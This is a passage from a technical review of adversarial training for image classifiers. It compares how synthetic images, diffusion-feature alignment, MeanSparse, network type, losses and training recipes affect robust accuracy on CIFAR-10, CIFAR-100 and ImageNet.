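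Robust accuracy on ImageNet depends on more than scale. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit for training robust models, and its basic recipe trains transformers for 300 epochs. Its Swin-B reached 47.42% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Another group's Swin-B, included in the AdvXL comparison, reached 56.2%, also after 300 epochs (384 million images). Since the network and the number of images were the same, the 9-point gap probably comes from the training recipe, possibly including the number of attack steps. The recipe likewise accounted for most of the 12 points that Singh and colleagues gained on a smaller network.

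The web images raise a harder problem, because the data explanation may account for AdvXL's largest gains. DataComp-1B contains pictures of thousands of kinds of objects, and many of them must show ImageNet classes, with captions that name them. If only one picture in a hundred did, that would be 13 million, ten times the size of ImageNet's training set. The ViT-g run would then have had far more than 1,300 real images per class, an abundance that CIFAR-100 lacks. Repeating the run without the web pictures whose captions name an ImageNet class would show how much of the gain depends on them, but the run is so expensive that nobody is likely to do this soon.

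Some of the web images may also be copies of ImageNet's validation images, which originally came from the web. A network that has trained on attacked versions of a test image, with a caption, has an unfair advantage on that image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* does not discuss this. Copies could account for part of the 11-point gain but are unlikely to explain most of it, because moving to ImageNet-21K and training for longer had already raised scores before any web images were added.

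No CIFAR-100 run comparable to AdvXL's, or to Bartoldson and colleagues' largest, seems to exist, so the scale explanation has no direct support there. The existing evidence counts against it, since Wang and colleagues used broadly similar computation for their largest CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 runs and the 28-point gap remained. A hundred classes may still need a larger network and more varied images than ten. AdvXL's ImageNet results make that believable, but they also suggest that extra computation would do little on CIFAR-100 without new images to train on.

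## Whether the methods that raised CIFAR-10 scores work on the harder datasets

Researchers developed most methods for raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and later tried some of them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The four explanations for the lower scores imply different outcomes for those trials.

### What each explanation predicts

If robust accuracy is lower on the harder datasets because they have too few images per class, adding synthetic images should help most on CIFAR-100 (500 real images per class), less on ImageNet (about 1,300), and least on CIFAR-10 (5,000).

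If robust accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because their classes are too many and too similar, extra training images should raise it on all three datasets without closing the gaps between them. Methods that give the network finer information than a class label, or train it against all the wrong classes at once, should then help more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

If image size is the cause, any method should have similar effects on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but a different effect on ImageNet. Changes to how a network takes in an image should matter much more on ImageNet than on the CIFAR datasets.

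If adversarial training has been too small in scale, the harder datasets should benefit most from larger networks, longer training and more efficient training, such as starting from the weights of a network that can already classify images.

Nobody has moved a whole recipe between the datasets without changing anything, so each of these predictions gets only a rough test.

### Four million synthetic images on ImageNet

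Wang, Pang and colleagues raised CIFAR scores most, by training on synthetic images from a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues applied this method to ImageNet. They generated 4 million images with LightningDiT, a diffusion model for ImageNet, and adversarially trained a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, each with and without these images. Both networks started from the weights of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. Training lasted 100 epochs, with the TRADES loss and three PGD steps. The table gives clean / robust accuracy at 4/255.

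| Network | Real images only | With synthetic images | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.91 / 49.40 | 74.40 / 54.34 | 4.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.75 / 51.62 | 74.67 / 54.88 | 3.26 |

These gains are much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.44 points over three runs. They come mainly from retention, which rose from 69% to 73% for ConvNeXt-B and from 70% to 73% for ViT-B/16. Against L2 attacks, which neither network met in training, the synthetic images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered ViT-B/16's by 2.5 points.

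Whether synthetic images helped more on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10 depends on which CIFAR-10 run is used for the comparison. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with seven different numbers of synthetic images, and there are three ways to match these runs to the ImageNet experiment.

| What is matched | Synthetic images on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 gain | ImageNet gain |
|---|---|---|---|
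| Total number, about 4 million | 5 million | 9.7 | 3.3 to 4.9 |
| Ratio to real images, about 3 to 1 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 3.3 to 4.9 |
| Number per class, about 4,000 | 50,000 | 1.3 | 3.3 to 4.9 |

The last row is the natural test of the data explanation, which is about images per class. In that row, ImageNet gained two and a half to four times as much as CIFAR-10, as we would expect if ImageNet's 1,300 real images per class were too few.

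But the two experiments differ in more than the number of images. The ImageNet experiment used half the attack budget and started from DINOv3, while the CIFAR-10 network started from random weights. Pretraining may already have provided some of the benefit of synthetic images, in which case the ImageNet gain underestimates how much they help.

The 4.9-point gain may also overstate how much synthetic images help. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B reached 54.4% after 50 epochs of adversarial training on real ImageNet images alone. Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B reached the same score with 4 million synthetic images, but scored 5 points lower without them. Some of the gain may therefore have only made up for a weaker training recipe, though the comparison is loose because the two networks differ in their first layers, starting weights and loss.

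### Copying features from a diffusion model

Huang and colleagues' own contribution is a second use for the diffusion model. To remove noise from a picture, such a model has to register what the picture shows, so its internal values describe the content. They add a little noise to a clean training image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the values in a middle layer. The classifier meanwhile processes the attacked version of the same image, and a small extra network translates its features into the diffusion model's format. The training loss is

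$$L = L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(\hat x)),\, h_{\mathrm{diff}}(x_t)\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $\hat x$ the attacked image, $x_t$ the slightly noisy clean one, $h$ and $h_{\mathrm{diff}}$ the features of the classifier and the diffusion model, and $g$ the translating network. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point the same way. The classifier is thus pushed to produce, for an attacked image, the features that the diffusion model gives for the clean one. The diffusion model plays no part after training. The method makes training about 4% slower on the CIFAR datasets and 13% slower on ImageNet.

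The next table gives clean / robust accuracy with and without this alignment.

| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Without alignment | With alignment | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62 / 55.27 | 89.18 / 57.71 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 / 63.35 | 92.32 / 64.09 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 / 67.31 | 93.17 / 67.86 | 0.55 |
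| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21 / 66.41 | 93.26 / 67.68 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 / 71.31 | 95.13 / 72.03 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34 / 35.72 | 69.85 / 36.27 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53 / 36.52 | 69.95 / 37.43 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91 / 49.40 | 74.53 / 51.77 | 2.37 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 / 54.34 | 76.30 / 56.42 | 2.08 |
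| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | none | 73.75 / 51.62 | 76.23 / 52.95 | 1.33 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 / 54.88 | 76.86 / 55.53 | 0.65 |

The alignment helped in every case, but it helped less where synthetic images were plentiful, which suggests that the benefits of the two methods partly overlap. In the closest match between the CIFAR datasets, a WideResNet-28-10 with 1 million synthetic images, it added 0.55 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. The gain was no larger on CIFAR-100 even though Huang and colleagues chose the strength of the alignment, $\lambda = 1.2$, by a sweep on that dataset and kept it for the others.

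Aligning a network with good features does not always make it more robust. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a classifier trained on the same noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% of the network without alignment. When they used features from DINOv3, CLIP or a masked image model on ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even at a twelfth of the usual alignment strength. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, added only 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.74 for the small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the method's gains evidently did not come from outside images.

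A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet from random weights reached 48.06%, compared with 54.88% for the network that started from DINOv3. This 6.8-point gain from pretraining is larger than the gain from either the synthetic images or the alignment. Alignment added 2.2 points to the network that started from random weights, over three times what it added to the pretrained one.

### A correction after training

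The *MeanSparse* operation, which the leaders in Bunzel's table use, needs no retraining. For every channel (one of the parallel streams of values inside a network), one pass over the training images gives the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. The finished network then applies this rule just before each activation function:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

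With a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.25$, every value between 0 and 0.2 becomes 0.1, and all other values stay the same. The reasoning is that values near the mean are the most common, so they carry the least information about the class, but an attacker can still use small changes in them. The pass over the training images took 102 seconds for a large CIFAR-10 network and 89 minutes for a ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet.

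The best $\alpha$ differs between networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack rose from 73.87% to 74.74% at $\alpha = 0.25$ and fell to 72.37% at 0.5. On ImageNet, a WideResNet variant lost 9 points at 0.5, while ConvNeXt-L was still improving.

Measured with AutoAttack on the same base networks, the method added 1.57 points on CIFAR-10, 2.11 on CIFAR-100 and 2.56 on ImageNet, but under the smooth-substitute attack the modified networks score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 points below the unmodified ones, respectively. The AutoAttack results alone would make it one of the few methods that help more on the harder datasets.

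The paper tested for this problem. On a small CIFAR-10 network with $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. But that attack is weak, because gradient attacks had already reduced the unmodified network's accuracy to 49.12%. Under an attack designed for the method, the modified network kept 53.56% accuracy, compared with 51.56% for the unmodified one. This attack penalised changes inside the flat zones, but the gradient of the classification loss still vanished there, so the attack still lacked some of the gradient information it needed. The larger apparent gain on ImageNet is therefore not evidence for any of the four explanations.

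### Convolutional networks and transformers

WideResNets fill the top of the CIFAR leaderboards on RobustBench, but the ImageNet leaders are Swin-L, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network. When *MeanSparse* appeared, a modified WideResNet ranked 4th on CIFAR-10 and its ImageNet counterpart ranked 12th.

One reason these methods are harder to use on ImageNet is the computation they need. Wu and colleagues report that WideResNet-70-16 uses 38.8 billion operations for one 32×32 image. The same network would need about 49 times as many for a 224×224 image, or 1,900 billion. ViT-B/2 needs 21.9 billion for a CIFAR image, which it cuts into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels. ViT-B/16 cuts an ImageNet image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, so it needs slightly less computation per image than ViT-B/2 does on CIFAR.

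Transformers did badly on CIFAR until they were trained with synthetic images. With only real CIFAR-10 images, a ViT-B/2 had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When nine tenths of each batch was synthetic, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Wu and colleagues do not use early stopping, so part of the gain must come from avoiding robust overfitting.

Transformers and convolutional networks differ little on all three datasets once both have enough images. With 50 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 beat WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, it beat the smaller WideResNet-28-10 by 0.8 points. On ImageNet, their transformer beat ConvNeXt-B by 2.2 points without synthetic images and by 0.5 with them. When they added both synthetic images and alignment, it trailed by 0.9 points.

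Scale mattered more than the type of network. On CIFAR-10, going from ViT-B/2 to the larger ViT-L/2 added 0.9 points, and tripling the training of ViT-B/2 to 6,000 epochs added 1.2 points. Training the larger network for 10,000 epochs added 3.7 points.

The training recipe has to change with the network, even on one dataset. SGD, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) for WideResNets, failed to produce a robust ViT-B/2. Lion, a newer optimizer, brought ViT-B/2 to 71.31% robust accuracy but improved a WideResNet by only 0.1 points. WideResNets did best with 80% synthetic images, and ViT-B/2 did best with 90%.

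### TRADES and losses on class scores

Plain adversarial training and TRADES are close relatives. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, write the common losses as

$$\ell(x) + \beta\,\big[\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big],$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on the clean image and $\ell(x')$ the loss on the attacked one. With $\beta = 1$ the clean term cancels and plain adversarial training remains. With $\beta = 1/2$ the two images count equally. TRADES replaces the bracket with its stability term. It also costs one more forward pass per training step, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*.

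On CIFAR-10, early stopping alone is enough for plain adversarial training to match TRADES, and the TRADES weight $\beta$ has little effect on robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6 for a ViT-B/2, its robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%.

Newer losses based on the network's class scores follow a similar pattern. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, IKL, a reworked version of the second term in TRADES, raised the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained without synthetic images from 55.27% to 57.15%. With 20 million synthetic images, it added only 0.44 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. ADR, which trains the network on softened labels, added nothing even without synthetic images. These gains seem to come largely from reducing overfitting, and synthetic images reduce it more effectively.

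The evidence on ImageNet is thinner. Adversarial logit pairing turned out to be unnecessary there. Singh and colleagues reached their 54.4% with plain adversarial training, while the ConvNeXt-B that Huang and colleagues trained with TRADES on real images reached 49.40%. The two runs differ in too many other ways to attribute the lower score to TRADES, but they give no reason to think TRADES helps on ImageNet.

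### A simpler recipe for ImageNet transformers

The usual recipe for training a vision transformer heavily distorts the training images by blending pairs of pictures, pasting parts of one into another, applying random filters and blanking out patches. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) found that this recipe does badly in adversarial training. With it, an XCiT-S12, a small transformer variant, reached 28.70% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 35.51% for a ResNet-50, although the transformer is more accurate under ordinary training.

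They searched for a better recipe on a subset of 100 random ImageNet classes, because searching on the full dataset would have taken too much compute. They tried all sixteen combinations of the four distortions. The best results came from using none of them, or only the blanking of patches, which gave 3.84 points more than using all four. They also raised the attack budget gradually at the start of training and applied a stronger penalty on large weights. With these changes, the XCiT-S12 gained 13.1 points on the full ImageNet. Their explanation is that attacks with only a few steps stay effective throughout training under the light recipe, so the network trains on harder examples.

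When Debenedetti and colleagues then adapted the ImageNet networks to four smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the light recipe's advantage was at most 5.5 points.

Singh and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice. They found that heavy distortion works from the first epoch if adversarial training starts from an ordinarily trained network. The distortion raised robust accuracy by 4.9 and 5.3 points for their two ConvNeXt-T networks, but changed it by between −0.4 and +0.3 points for the other four, which were vision transformers and a hybrid design. Training a ConvNeXt with heavy distortion from random weights failed for them as well. The disagreement therefore seems to come partly from the type of network and partly from the starting point.

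A good training recipe can matter more than a larger network. Mao and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 for 300 epochs with heavy distortion and got 43.04% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues reached 48.1% with a smaller transformer, a ViT-S, using pretrained weights and a convolutional stem.

### The gains side by side

The table shows the change in robust accuracy, in points, from adding each method. The CIFAR figures are for a budget of 8/255 and the ImageNet figures for 4/255. The networks also differ between columns. A dash means the experiments above give no figure.

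| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images (1 million on CIFAR, 4 million on ImageNet) | +8.4 | +8.7 | +3.3 to +4.9 |
| Alignment with a diffusion model, real images only | +2.4 | – | +1.3 to +2.4 |
| Alignment with a diffusion model, on top of synthetic images | +0.6 to +1.3 | +0.6 to +0.9 | +0.7 to +2.1 |
| MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 |
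| MeanSparse, under the stronger attack | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Transformer in place of a convolutional network | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.9 to +2.2 |
| IKL loss | +0.4 to +1.9 | – | – |
| Starting from an ordinarily trained network | – | – | +4.5 to +9.9 |
| Light recipe in place of heavy distortion | at most +5.5 | at most +5.5 | +13.1 |

The data and class explanations predict different results for CIFAR-100. If the number of images per class were the main problem, synthetic images should have helped CIFAR-100 clearly more than CIFAR-10. The absolute gains were almost equal, and so were the gains from alignment. This supports the class explanation, which implies that the gap remains whatever one adds. One could still defend the data explanation by noting that CIFAR-100 had the larger relative gain (29%, compared with 15% on CIFAR-10) and that its generator was trained on few real images, but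 the second argument could explain away almost any result with synthetic images.

The class explanation has less support for its more specific predictions. If it is right, diffusion features should help most on datasets with many classes, because they contain much finer information than a label. They did for ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, but not for ViT-B/16, and not on CIFAR-100. The EMMA loss gained slightly more with more classes, as predicted, but only in certified training.

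On ImageNet the main disagreement is between the data and scale explanations, and pretraining is the most informative case. Pretraining seems to help mostly by giving adversarial training an easier start, which favours the scale explanation, or at least the view that ImageNet networks were poorly trained. Singh and colleagues gained 4.5 to 9.9 points by starting from networks that had seen only ImageNet, and starting from the larger ImageNet-21k collection added almost nothing more. Huang and colleagues gained 6.8 points by starting from DINOv3, which had seen a huge number of outside pictures, and that result alone would appear to support the data explanation.

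Heavy distortion of the training images lowered robust accuracy on the 100-class subset. Distortion makes a small training set more varied, so it should have helped with only about 130,000 images. Its failure also suggests that the networks were struggling to learn the images they had.

The best evidence that the CIFAR-10 methods also work on harder datasets comes from synthetic images, which raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 3.3 to 4.9 points in networks that already had strong starting weights. AdvXL's results are consistent with this, since extra computation helped little on ImageNet until the researchers also added new images.

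Allowing for the number of patches, a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10 received an estimated nearly three times as much computation in adversarial training as one trained on ImageNet. Both used synthetic images. The CIFAR-10 network, ViT-B/2, trained on 100 million images with 11 passes each, while the ImageNet network, ViT-B/16, trained on about 128 million with 4 passes each, if an epoch is one pass over ImageNet's own training set. This fits the scale explanation, although counting DINOv3's pretraining would reverse the comparison.

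The two CIFAR datasets respond alike and ImageNet responds differently, as the image-size explanation predicts. But the difference has no consistent direction, since ImageNet gained less than the CIFAR datasets from synthetic images and as much or more from alignment. The clearest effect of image size in these experiments is that larger images require more computation. This rules out the largest WideResNets at full resolution and leads researchers to use three attack steps instead of ten, but it supports the scale explanation as much as the image-size one. The convolutional stem is the exception, since it improved ImageNet networks by changing only how they first process the image.
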